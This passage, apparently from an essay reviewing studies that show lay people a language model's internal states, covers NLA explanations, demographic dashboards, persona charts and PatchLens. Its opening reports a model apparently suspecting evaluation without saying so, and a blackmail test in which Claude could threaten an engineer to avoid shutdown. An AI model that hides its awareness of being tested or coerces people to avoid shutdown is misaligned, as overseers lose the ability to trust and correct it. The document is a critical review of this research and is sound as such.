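The explanations people most want to confirm are also the hardest to confirm. During safety tests, the NLA's texts often suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, even when it never wrote so. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so the researchers tested whether they could change the signs of awareness. The signs increased when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, without any belief about being tested, would produce the same results. The experiments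 don't rule this out. The difference may not matter for some purposes, since a company that wants its tests to resemble real use would like to know about either state.

Contrary to what Šekrst and Geld suggest, the safeguards are at least partly available for hidden motives. Researchers can plant a cause, as in the audit, and count how often someone using an NLA finds it. With enough such cases, they could estimate an error rate for claims about a model's processing. Results so far are mixed. The audit was a modest success, but Denamganaï's hint experiment was a failure. In a similar test by Bazzani and Mossing, after the first fifth of training the texts got no better at revealing whether a hint had misled the model.

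So the safeguards largely answer the objection for researchers who use the texts as leads and have the tools to follow them up, but they do little for a person who has only the text. Šekrst and Geld propose printing the identifying and explanatory parts in separate fields and marking any untested explanation as a hypothesis, which could help such a reader.

### "Thoughts" in public

The paper's abstract is more cautious than Anthropic's announcement. The abstract promises "plausible interpretations of model internals", while the announcement's subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". According to the announcement, activations "encode Claude's thoughts", and the method "does speak for itself—literally", unlike earlier tools that needed trained researchers. However, the paper also refers to what Claude "believed", and the announcement warns that the texts can be wrong and repeats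 the advice about themes and confirmation. But a reader who stops after the first few paragraphs of the announcement will not reach the warning.

The announcement also calls an explanation "good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". This is a fair summary of the training, but a lay reader could easily take it to mean that the researchers had checked the explanations for accuracy.

Others repeated the stronger language. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, introduced a public demonstration on Neuronpedia as a way to "read a model's internal thoughts in plain English", although they also prominently warned about confabulation. Šekrst and Geld cite a news report that described the method as exposing an AI's inner monologue. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s Natural Language Autoencoders Decode Claude’s Internal Thoughts as Text* reported that the models "appeared to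 underreport the frequency of safety testing". Anthropic had written that the models seemed to suspect they were being tested more often than they let on. The article's writer evidently found the announcement readable enough to paraphrase, but turned a claim about the models' unspoken suspicions into a claim that they understated how often tests took place.

### What a lay reader might get wrong

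One text from a safety test reads, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." A separate model wrote it afterwards from a single activation in Claude, in a style it had learned from Claude's guesses, and might have worded it differently on another run. A reader who doesn't know this may think the words are Claude's own private thoughts and take the "me" as a confession, or even as evidence that Claude is conscious, which is one of the misreadings Šekrst and Geld fear.

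Numbers based on the texts can mislead in the same way. According to the announcement, NLAs indicate that Claude is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks. In the paper, a transcript counts as "aware" if a grader flags the text at any one of 50 randomly chosen positions, and a phrase as slight as "Consistent with swebench task format" can be enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how often the model believes it is being evaluated, which is how a reader would naturally interpret the 26%.

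Readers may also be misled by what an NLA's text omits. The hint experiment shows that a cause can be present in the activation but absent from the text, so a regulator who sees no mention of deception might wrongly conclude that the model was not deceiving anyone. In the blackmail test, where Claude could threaten an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA's text showed signs of awareness less often than Claude's written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 positions tended to miss the relevant passage.

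These are predictions about lay readers, and no published study seems to have tested them. Language models have done most of the reading in experiments on NLAs. The human judgments that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report came from two of the paper's authors, who graded 186 texts to check an automatic grader. Denamganaï used language models as stand-ins because a human reader "cannot be run at the scale our measurements need".

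The nearest evidence is *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning* (Forrest, Sripada and colleagues, 2018), which put into words the output of LIME, an older method that estimates which parts of an input influenced a prediction. People rated the worded explanations higher than LIME's original output, but the results of a comprehension test were less clear. LIME does not look at a model's internals, so the finding may not apply to NLAs. If it does, ratings of how clear an NLA's text is will be poor evidence of whether people understood it. Readers who are baffled by "L9H9" or "query parameters" know they are missing something, but they can misunderstand a sentence about a model planning to rhyme with "rabbit" without noticing.

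## Showing users a chart of a chatbot's internal state

Research groups at Harvard and MIT have each built a chatbot that displays readings from inside the model while people use it. The Harvard dashboard showed users what the model had inferred about them. The MIT chart showed which personality traits a user's instructions would bring out in the chatbot. Both used everyday words such as "adolescent" or "empathetic", so users didn't have to interpret feature labels or circuit diagrams. Users liked the displays, but there is much less evidence that the displays helped them understand the chatbot.

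### What the chatbot infers about its user

In 2023, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box* that the chatbot recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress. Viégas and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the model had an internal record of a user's gender. In 2024, their Harvard lab presented TalkTuner, a dashboard for one of Meta's open Llama models. It sits beside the conversation and shows the model's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence level for each.

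The estimates come from linear probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on activations from conversations where they already know the answer, such as the user's age group. Training gives the probe a weight for each number in the activation. To make an estimate, the probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the probe for "older adult" had weights of 2 and −1. For the activation (1.5, 1), the total would be 2, and the usual formula, 1/(1 + e⁻²), gives a probability of 88%.

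A probe has its label from the start, whereas someone has to work out what an SAE feature means after training. This makes the display easy to read, but it also means the probe can only choose among the groups its makers thought of, and it will produce an estimate even when the conversation contains little evidence. According to Weaver, a greeting like "Hi, how are you?" could move the age estimate from "child" to "adolescent" or "adult".

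Users could also correct the estimates. When someone moved a slider from "middle class" to "upper class", the program shifted the model's activations in the corresponding direction, which could change the chatbot's answers.

Nineteen students tried the dashboard, and seven said it made the chatbot more transparent. Some felt validated when an estimate was right, while others felt watched. One participant would "rather see it and be able to adjust it" if the model was going to make such estimates anyway. These comments are good evidence of how the students felt, but a person can resent the label "older adult" without knowing how it affects the answers. A better sign of understanding would be whether they can predict how a particular answer will change when they move a slider.

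### Whether the dashboard's readings are true

An accurate probe does not necessarily show that the model has formed a picture of the user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple properties of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

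If the floor is 0.95 and the ceiling is 1, for example, a probe that scores 0.97 has recovered only 40% of a very small gap. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, against a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of their claims held, but the text largely explained others. TalkTuner's probes could have this problem too, because they were trained on synthetic conversations, and a language model asked to write like an older adult may use words that reveal the age.

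The sliders are better evidence that the model uses this information, because changing the activations with them changed the chatbot's answers. A high probe score alone can't show that the model uses it. But the sliders don't show that the estimate on the screen is right for a particular user.

The dashboard may often be wrong about users in real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on two large collections of conversations whose participants had reported their own age, gender, education and other details. The probes generally did slightly better than guessing in some of the later layers. For Gemma 3 12B on one of the collections, most scores stayed below 0.3 on macro F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, weights all groups equally and has a maximum of 1. When asked to state each user's details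 outright, a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, did better than always naming the most common group on only two of seven attributes. These models are different from TalkTuner's, and each estimate rested on a single conversation, but people would use a dashboard under much the same conditions.

Even a correct estimate could mislead a user about the reason for an answer. At the end of the conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about what salary to ask for. Where the recommendations differed significantly between groups, the most distant groups were about $360 apart on average and never more than $571. Recommendations for individual conversations differed by up to $20,000, and the topic of the conversation predicted them much better than the user's background did. A woman who received a low figure while the dashboard displayed "female" might blame her gender, even though the figure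 depended more on her having chatted about travel. Participants in a 2025 workshop on the dashboard, which Weaver describes, similarly worried that interfaces of this kind can simplify a system in ways that obscure it.

### How a persona vector turns activations into a trait

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, November 2025) tested a chart on people recruited from the general public. Many people now create their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the instructions that set a chatbot's character before any conversation begins, and the chart was meant to help them see what their instructions would do. Its eight scales were empathy, sociability, encouragement, humour, formality, toxicity, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each had a label at either end, such as "empathetic" and "unempathetic".

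The readings came from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To find the one for empathy, the researchers had Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs of system prompts, in which one prompt asked for compassion and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama 3.2 3B, the small model behind the chatbot, answered every question under every prompt, which made 400 answers. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the empathy of each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers discarded answers that did not match their instructions, averaged the activations over the remaining ones, and subtracted:

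*b* = mean activation of empathetic answers − mean activation of unempathetic answers

The chart needs a score for the user's own system prompt. The researchers took the activation *a* at the last token of that prompt and measured how far it extends in the direction of *b*:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

Suppose again that each activation has two numbers. If the empathetic answers average (1, 3) and the unempathetic ones (−2, −1), then *b* is (3, 4), and its length ‖*b*‖ is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A user's prompt with the activation (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2. Another prompt, with the activation (1, −2), scores (1 × 3 − 2 × 4)/5 = −1.

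To make traits comparable, the researchers divided each positive score by the highest score they could get from prompts written to be as empathetic as possible, and each negative score by the size of the lowest. If these extremes were 4 and −2, prompts scoring 2 and −1 would appear on the chart as 50% empathetic and 50% unempathetic, although one score is twice as far from zero as the other. The percentages are therefore relative to the most extreme prompts that Claude Haiku happened to write. They don't measure the share of replies that will be empathetic, though a lay reader might well interpret them that way. The researchers also found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

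To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku write 25 new prompts for each trait, five at each of five levels of intensity. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the intended levels and calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for.

| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociability, formality, humour, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
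| Hallucination | 0.34 |

These values are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best-performing layer using the same prompts that produced the values. The researchers suggest that hallucination did worst because it is hard to produce on demand, and that the model's safety training may have interfered with the safety-related traits. Hallucination and sycophancy are among the traits that users most need to be warned about. The chart showed them in the same way as the others, so users had no indication that the reading for hallucination was much less reliable than the one for empathy.

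R² also does not measure whether a score of zero means neutral. If both numbers in every activation in the example were higher by 2, *b* would stay the same, but the second prompt's activation would become (3, 0) and its score would rise from −1 to 1.8. The chart would then label the same prompt "empathetic" instead of "unempathetic". R² would not change, because adding the same amount to every score does not affect how well a straight line fits. The published procedure does not ensure that a chatbot scoring zero is neither warm nor cold.

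### Eighty people and a chatbot for hard times

Karny and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All were in the US, spoke English and had a laptop or desktop computer. They ranged in age from 20 to 69, with an average of 42. The researchers did not select for technical knowledge, so the participants are more like the general public than Harvard students are, though a few may have worked with AI.

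Each person wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. Before chatting with it, they predicted where it would fall on each of the eight scales, rated how well they could foresee unintended behaviour, and said how much they trusted it. Then 42 of them saw the chart, a ring of coloured wedges that were longer for stronger traits, with a short explanation of how to read it. The other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone could chat for ten minutes and go back to edit the prompt at any point. Afterwards they answered the trust and foresight questions again but did not repeat their predictions.

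### Eleven misjudged traits

The researchers split the eight scales into 16 traits, one for each end, and dropped "toxic" because no prompt had scored above zero on it. For 11 of the remaining 15, the average prediction differed significantly from the average score. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual, honest, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. The errors for "respectful" and "antisocial" were smaller. All 80 participants made these predictions before seeing a chart, so the errors reflect what people expect without help.

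In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the study, Pataranutaporn says people "incorrectly predicted its personality" on 11 of 15 traits. But the study compared predictions with the internal scores, and nobody rated how the chatbots behaved in conversation. Suppose a woman predicts 9 out of 10 for empathy, which becomes 0.8 on a scale where the midpoint is 0, and the chatbot's internal score is 0.5. The study counts this as overestimation even if every reply she received was warm. She also has no way of knowing that a score of 1 stands for the most empathetic prompt Claude Haiku could write.

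Participants did know something about their chatbots, since their predictions correlated positively with the scores for all 15 traits, at 0.68 for empathy. But their empathy predictions were too high overall. A misplaced zero point would produce the same pattern, because it would shift the level without changing how people ranked relative to one another. Karny and colleagues also suggest that the rating scale may have contributed, because participants rated each pair of opposite traits on one coarse scale, and converting those ratings may have made the predictions look more extreme than people intended.

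The errors may well be partly real. People who have just written "be honest" into a prompt could easily overrate its effect, and in the interview Pataranutaporn points out that a warm chatbot makes problems harder to recognise. To establish that the errors were real, the researchers would have needed independent judges to rate the conversations. The count of 11 is also inflated, because expecting too much honesty and expecting too little sycophancy are largely the same mistake, counted once at each end of a scale.

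### More trust and the same chatbots

Users who saw the chart rated it an average of 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for whether they would want it again. The two groups behaved very similarly.

| | Chart | No chart | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot after chatting (out of 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | .042 |
| Reached the character they wanted (out of 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | .315 |
| Different prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 | .783 |
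| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 | .452 |

The two groups' finished chatbots also had similar scores on every trait, so there is no sign that people who saw the chart rewrote their prompts to reduce traits such as sycophancy. Nor were they more confident than the other group that they could foresee unintended behaviour (p = .525), or negative behaviour in particular (p = .440).

That self-rated confidence is the study's only evidence on whether the chart improved prediction. Participants took no knowledge quiz like the one in *PatchLens*, and none had to predict the chatbot's reply to a new message. The chart might have made their predictions better or worse without changing their confidence, so the lack of a difference in confidence doesn't show whether they understood more.

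Karny and colleagues report that the chart "significantly increased user trust", but the evidence for this is weak. They compared the two groups' survey answers using ten tests, three of which concerned answers given before the chart appeared. The chart could have affected only the other seven. If it had no effect and the seven tests were independent, there would still be a 30% chance that at least one would produce a p-value below .05 (1 − 0.95⁷). The researchers did not correct for this. The simplest correction would require a p-value below .007, and the p-value for trust was .042.

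The chart group was also somewhat more trusting at the start, though not significantly (p = .193). The groups did not differ significantly in how much each person's trust changed between the two surveys (p = .437). This comparison is more relevant because it removes differences that existed before anyone saw the chart. Karny and colleagues mention the result, but describe it as two groups on similar paths that "arrived at different endpoints".

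Even if the effect on trust is real, it would be welcome only if the chatbots deserved more trust. The two groups' chatbots had similar scores. Karny and colleagues think the chart reassured people by letting them see how their prompts affected the model, without giving them an inflated sense of control. They take this as a sign that transparency can support informed consent. But people might also trust a chatbot more simply because it comes with a polished scientific chart. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could have shown some participants a chart with the scores of another participant's chatbot. If that raised trust as much, the chart's content would not explain the increase. The researchers also didn't check whether people understood the chart, and consent based on a chart is hard to call informed unless people understand it.

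### Why the chart made so little difference

Karny and colleagues suggest several reasons why the chart had no effect on people's designs. The task may have been too easy, since almost any sensible prompt produces an acceptable emotional-support chatbot. Toxicity or hallucination may not have seemed relevant to the task. People may need many sessions with the chart to learn how changes in wording affect it. They may also have looked at it without thinking hard, in which case the interface could prompt them to reason about the consequences of what they had written. Participants in both groups also complained that ten minutes was too short. In the interview, Pataranutaporn concludes more generally that "transparency alone is not enough".

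The first explanation fits the data well. People in both groups were already very satisfied with their chatbots and wrote an average of only 1.6 prompts each, so most had little reason to revise anything. The study was also fairly small, with about 40 people in each group, so it had a good chance of detecting only differences of 0.6 standard deviations or more. The results make a large effect on the number of prompts unlikely, but the study could have missed a moderate one.

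One participant's comment suggests that the chart can be useful. This person had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the model was not prioritizing them, and then received false information from the chatbot. The researchers hoped the chart would provide this kind of warning. However, this is a single case, and it may have involved the hallucination scale, the least reliable of the eight.

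### A chart that changes during the conversation

The same team has since run a larger study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), that comes closer to testing understanding. They recruited 246 people in the US through Prolific, again without selecting for technical knowledge, and used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and six traits. This time participants read a system prompt instead of designing a chatbot. They rated the chatbot they expected the prompt to produce on each trait, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again. Everyone did this once without a chart. In a second session, with a different system prompt, 81 people again had no chart, 85 had a fixed chart based on the prompt alone, and 80 had a chart that changed after every message. A panel below the changing chart showed the history of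 one trait at a time.

The researchers measured each person's error as the typical distance between their ratings and the internal scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. Without a chart, the average error was about 0.6 to 0.7 and was larger after the conversation than before. In the second session, people with either chart had smaller errors after chatting than people without one (*d* = −0.36, about a third of a standard deviation). The changing chart helped more than the fixed one (*d* = −0.32).

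This study improves on the first because participants used the chart and then answered questions that had right answers, but those answers were the chart's own readings. When participants rated the chatbot before the conversation, the chart was next to the form, and the researchers treat that task mainly as a check that people could read the chart. They argue that participants could not simply copy their later ratings from the chart, because the ratings covered the whole conversation and the chart displayed one moment at a time. However, the history panel let an attentive user estimate each trait's average by eye. The result is good evidence that lay people can read such a chart and remember what it displayed, but it doesn't establish that they can predict what the chatbot will do.

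The larger study also casts doubt on the earlier finding about trust, because its results point in the opposite direction. Trust rose significantly among the people who had no chart, by 0.27 points out of 7, and so did their confidence in predicting the chatbot, by 0.41 points. The groups with charts showed no significant increase in either. Karny and colleagues conclude that charts temper overconfidence. They may be right, but a significant rise in one group and none in the others does not by itself show that the groups differed.

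One participant, P224, illustrates the problem of using internal scores as the standard. P224 asked the chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator, and saw the chart change but preferred to judge by the replies. P224 gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The internal empathy score was negative throughout, averaging −0.38, so the researchers call this "the largest possible miss on this trait", though they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. They rely on activations because a model may have a tendency, such as flattery, that doesn't show in its text. That could explain the difference, but so could a scale with its zero point in the wrong place. The team validated the scores against the intensity that Claude had aimed for when writing system prompts, and three people confirmed that the prompts matched it, but nobody compared the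 scores with how empathetic readers found the replies. If independent readers had rated P224's conversation, the researchers would know whether the participant's rating or the internal score was the more accurate measure of how the chatbot behaved.

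## A knowledge quiz after inspecting a model's layers

PatchLens, a browser tool from Northeastern University, lets people without AI training run two research techniques on a model themselves, whereas the personality charts showed people conclusions that researchers had already drawn from a model's activations. The paper *PatchLens* describes the tool and a trial in which 61 non-specialists used either PatchLens or a rival tool and then took a quiz. The trial is the most direct test so far of what non-specialists learn from researchers' own methods, although the quiz covered language models in general and not the methods.

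### Reading an activation and swapping it

The last step in a language model turns the final layer's activation into a probability for every token the model knows. The first technique, the logit lens, applies that same step to the activations of earlier layers:

probabilities = softmax(*W* · *h*)

Here *h* is the activation and *W* holds a row of weights for every token. Multiplying a row by the activation gives that token's score. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1.

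Suppose a model can output only three words, and each of its activations is a pair of numbers. It is completing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The activation at "of" is (1, 1) at a middle layer and (3, 0) at the last layer.

| Word | Weights | Middle layer: score | Middle layer: probability | Last layer: score | Last layer: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 2 | 24% | 6 | 95% |
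| France | (1, 2) | 3 | 67% | 3 | 5% |
| Rome | (0, 1) | 1 | 9% | 0 | 0.2% |

The lens would show "France" at the middle layer and "Paris" at the last. PatchLens displays these readings as a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the most probable token, and clicking it lists the next most probable ones.

The readings are easy to misinterpret. When the developers ran the Eiffel Tower prompt on Llama 3.1 70B, the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. "France" seems to reflect something the model has retrieved about the tower, since it makes no sense as a guess at the next word in the prompt, which is "is". Later layers may also overwrite a token that ranks first early on, and the model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens.

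The second technique, activation patching, tests whether an activation affects the answer. It takes three runs:

1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The program saves the activation at "Tower" in layer 20.
2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".
3. The model runs on the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 the program replaces the activation at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the saved one. The remaining layers compute as usual, and the model now answers "Paris".

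In PatchLens, the user does this by dragging a cell from one grid to the other. The change to "Paris" in particular is informative because a patch that merely damaged the computation could have produced any answer. The result shows that this activation was enough to change this answer, but not that the model stores the tower's location only there or that the same patch would work with other landmarks. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

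*PatchLens* goes a little further, claiming that a successful patch establishes that the answer depended on the tokens the learner read in the cell. This is too strong, because the patch moves the whole activation, including what the lens does not display. A user who drags a cell showing "France" and gets "Paris" has learned that something in the activation affected the answer, but not that "France" did.

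A failed patch is even harder for beginners to interpret. They can't tell whether the relevant information is somewhere else, as a researcher would conclude, or whether the prompt was badly chosen or the tool is broken.

### Why some philosophy students left less confident

Before designing the tool, the developers held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students at a summer school. None had a background in machine-learning research. The students used only the logit lens, in a Python notebook, and then investigated questions of their own.

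Ten students finished, and nine of them found something potentially interesting. One was looking for gender stereotypes and wrote a prompt that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", then left "pilot" for the model to pair. "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers, but the model's final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw a general conclusion from this, which is reasonable given that it was a single prompt.

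Most students said the workshop had expanded their understanding of how models generate text. Some became more confident in explaining the process, but others, who had been the most confident beforehand, became less confident. One reported being "more aware of how confused I am".

The logit lens upset the students' existing picture of a chatbot without giving them a new one, and several things in the workshop could have contributed. The students were surprised that a model computes a prediction at every token of the prompt, not only at the end, and spent much of the session discussing it. The model was a "base" model, which only continues text, so it behaved unlike the assistants they knew. Ten of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the coloured grids that researchers use to present logit-lens results.

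The developers interpret the lost confidence as "recalibration rather than loss", because the same students were making competent observations. They may well be right, but the workshop had no quiz to check the ratings against. People who start near the top of a scale also have more room to move down than up, so some of the drop could have appeared even if the workshop had taught the students nothing about themselves.

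Because of the workshop, PatchLens replaces code with clicking and dragging and opens by explaining how the model differs from an assistant. It also adds patching, because students wanted to intervene as well as observe.

### The trial

The developers recruited 61 participants through Prolific, accepting only people who had no formal background in AI and were at least moderately interested in how AI language tools work. Of these, 52 used generative AI at least several times a week. The developers randomly assigned 32 participants to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, which Cho, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Transformer Explainer* (2024). Transformer Explainer is an animated diagram of GPT-2, running live in the browser. Users can type in their own text, open each component to see the arithmetic, and adjust settings that make the output more or less random.

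After using their tool, participants answered 13 four-option multiple-choice questions. One question quoted a hypothetical model output, "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", and asked what the "99%" represents. It is generated text like the rest of the sentence, not a measurement. Another asked what a chatbot is doing when it explains why it gave an answer. The correct answer is that it is writing more predicted text, which may sound plausible but does not come from a record of its internal steps.

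The questions test useful knowledge, but the developers limited them to what either tool could teach. The quiz therefore doesn't test whether users understand what a cell in the grid means or what a successful patch establishes. Someone could score 13 and still believe that the Tower patch had revealed the only place where the model stores the location of Paris.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer | Difference (95% interval) |
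|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Share correct | 57% | 67% | |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 0.16 (−0.33 to 0.65) |

Guessing would give 3.25 correct answers on average. With the same correction for guessing as in the matching tests, PatchLens users knew about 43% of the answers and Transformer Explainer users about 56%.

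### Neither an advantage nor equality

The interval for the difference in correct answers includes zero, so the trial does not establish that Transformer Explainer taught more, or that the tools taught equally well. Showing that they taught equally well would require deciding in advance how small a difference is negligible, say one question, and then finding that the whole interval fell within one question of zero. This interval extends to almost three questions in Transformer Explainer's favour. It extends only about a third of a question in PatchLens's favour, which counts against a large benefit from PatchLens. The trial was too small to settle the matter, since it could reliably detect only differences of 2.20 questions or more.

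The estimate is also sensitive to who is excluded. The developers had excluded six people, four of whom had retaken the screening survey until their answers qualified them. Including all six shrinks the gap from 1.22 questions to 0.54. Random assignment also left the Transformer Explainer group more interested in learning about AI, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, while the PatchLens group had used AI and read about it somewhat more. Adjusting for two of these imbalances barely changed the result. The Transformer Explainer group scored higher in every version of the analysis, so the evidence slightly favors that tool.

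Participants also rated how well they could explain each of the quiz's nine topics. The two groups gave themselves almost the same ratings, even though one answered 57% of the questions correctly and the other 67%. That difference in accuracy might be due to chance, so these results don't establish that PatchLens made people overconfident. In both groups, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. The ratings were less informative about particular topics, and 15 of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on all nine.

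### The question about weights

After the trial, the developers compared the wording of every question with the text of both tools and found a problem with question K7. In K7, a user shows a chatbot three movie reviews labelled positive or negative, then asks it to classify a new one. Participants have to say what changes inside the model. The right answer is that the model takes the examples as part of its input "and its weights are not changed". Two of the three wrong answers also mention weights.

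Transformer Explainer uses the word "weights" for the numbers that training adjusts. The PatchLens tutorial also teaches that examples in a prompt are just more input, by having people give the model a few worked examples and watch it continue the pattern, but it never mentions weights. A PatchLens user could therefore have understood the idea and still not known which quiz answer expressed it.

Removing K7 reduces the gap from 1.22 questions to 0.91, because the share of people who got K7 right was about 31 percentage points higher with Transformer Explainer. On the other 12 questions, the average gap was under eight percentage points. K7 was the only question about how examples in a prompt work, so the trial has no other evidence on whether PatchLens users understood that topic.

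PatchLens may have taught the idea badly, so the 31 points don't prove that vocabulary was the problem. A plainer question could have separated the two explanations, such as "Another user then asks the chatbot to classify the same review, without giving any examples. Do the first user's examples affect the answer?" Anyone who understands the idea can answer no without knowing what a weight is.

Wording can also help people answer correctly without understanding. The right answers to the questions about "99% sure" and about a chatbot's explanation of itself both describe the words as "generated text, predicted" in the usual way. A participant who has picked up that phrase might choose it both times without being able to say what it implies. The label about the Dart programming language had the same weakness in the matching tests.

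### No starting point

The developers did not give the quiz before people used the tools, because they wanted to save time and avoid alerting people to what they would have to learn. These are reasonable concerns, and random assignment still allows a fair comparison between the two tools. But with no pre-test and no group that took the quiz without using either tool, the trial can't show that anyone learned anything. People who use chatbots several times a week might have scored 7 or 8 out of 13 before they started. It is also possible that people learned a great deal with each tool.

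A third group that took the quiz without a tool would have settled this without alerting people to the questions, since nobody would have seen them twice. It would also have shown how much of the quiz is common knowledge. At least one question looks easy for almost anyone. It asks which of four products is generative AI, and the right answer is a chatbot that writes a new paragraph on any topic. The other options are a spam filter, a navigation app and face unlock.

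### What people did with the tools

Of the 32 participants who used PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, for a total of 78 prompts. Only one of the 29 participants who used Transformer Explainer did so, and that person wrote a single prompt.

Much of this difference comes from the design of the tools. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests that users try their own prompts. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already entered, and nine people never ran anything else. Nearly all the others who typed something only added words to the end of that sentence.

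The prompts are better evidence of engagement than the count. One unit of the tutorial demonstrates that the model knows only what is in the prompt, using a sentence about a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier. One participant, who had evidently understood what the example was for, adapted it to "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Another turned a pattern of false arithmetic into a claim that cats are made up of small mice. However, the trial didn't measure how well people interpreted their results, which is harder than thinking up an experiment.

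PatchLens users also reported less mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. In a random pair with one person from each group, the PatchLens user would be 38 percentage points more likely to have given the lower rating than the higher one (95% interval 12 to 61). The groups clearly differed on only this one of the four measures of experience, and the difference remains significant after a simple correction for testing four measures (p = .009). Less effort is welcome if people learn as much, but we can't tell from the trial whether they did.

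In written comments, about a third of PatchLens users reported trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. One PatchLens user spent a long time on patching and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work". Among Transformer Explainer users, 45% mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge and 34% said they were confused, while fewer than 10% of PatchLens users raised either problem. The two researchers who sorted the comments often disagreed before discussing them, so the percentages are rough, but gaps this large probably reflect real differences.

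### Earlier studies of interactive lessons

Cho and colleagues, who developed Transformer Explainer, tested it in a trial published in 2026. They randomly assigned people from Prolific to use the tool, read a popular blog post or watch a popular video series for up to 45 minutes. Participants had to be interested in the subject and rate themselves as unfamiliar with generative AI. However, 30% had a background in computer science or information technology, so some may not strictly have been lay people. The 90 people in the final sample took a seven-question quiz without access to the material. The tool's users got 73.3% right, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = .021 for both). People who watched the videos scored about as low as the blog readers but rated their understanding about as high as the tool's users did.

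The pattern across questions suggests that interacting with the model helped. The tool's advantage over the blog was clearest on how the model chooses among possible next words, which users could explore by moving sliders. Scores were comparatively low on the one component that had no interactive display. However, the researchers excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, some because they spent too little time on their material or could not answer simple questions about it. These exclusions depended on what people did after being assigned to one of the three groups, so they may have removed different sorts of people from each. The researchers also tested only whether the tool was better, not whether it was worse, which makes it easier to reach significance.

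This trial also had no pre-test and no comparison group that went without the material. Its questions cover parts found in every model of this type, such as what the "query" and "key" do in attention. A person can learn this without being able to say anything about why a particular model answered "Rome".

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, did include a pre-test and a group that received no lesson. They assigned 605 American adults to one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, or the assumptions built into datasets. Within each topic, some people used an interactive web article, some read the same content as a PDF, and some had no lesson. Everyone answered questions about realistic cases before and after. Scores on the language-model topic fell in all three groups, but scores on the other topics mostly rose.

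Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. *PatchLens* suggests that the article gave learners the wrong kind of picture. Neither explains why people who got no lesson also did worse. A simpler possibility is that the second set of questions was harder, which would lower scores whatever people had read. The questions before the lesson were about a model that summarises scientific papers, and those after it were about a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to draft a court document. Giving half of each group the lawyer questions first and the other half the summariser questions first would have removed this problem.

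The lesson may also have had little to do with the questions. In the interactive article, readers hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model predicts in its place. This teaches them something about how a model makes predictions, but not much about which tasks a lawyer should trust it with.

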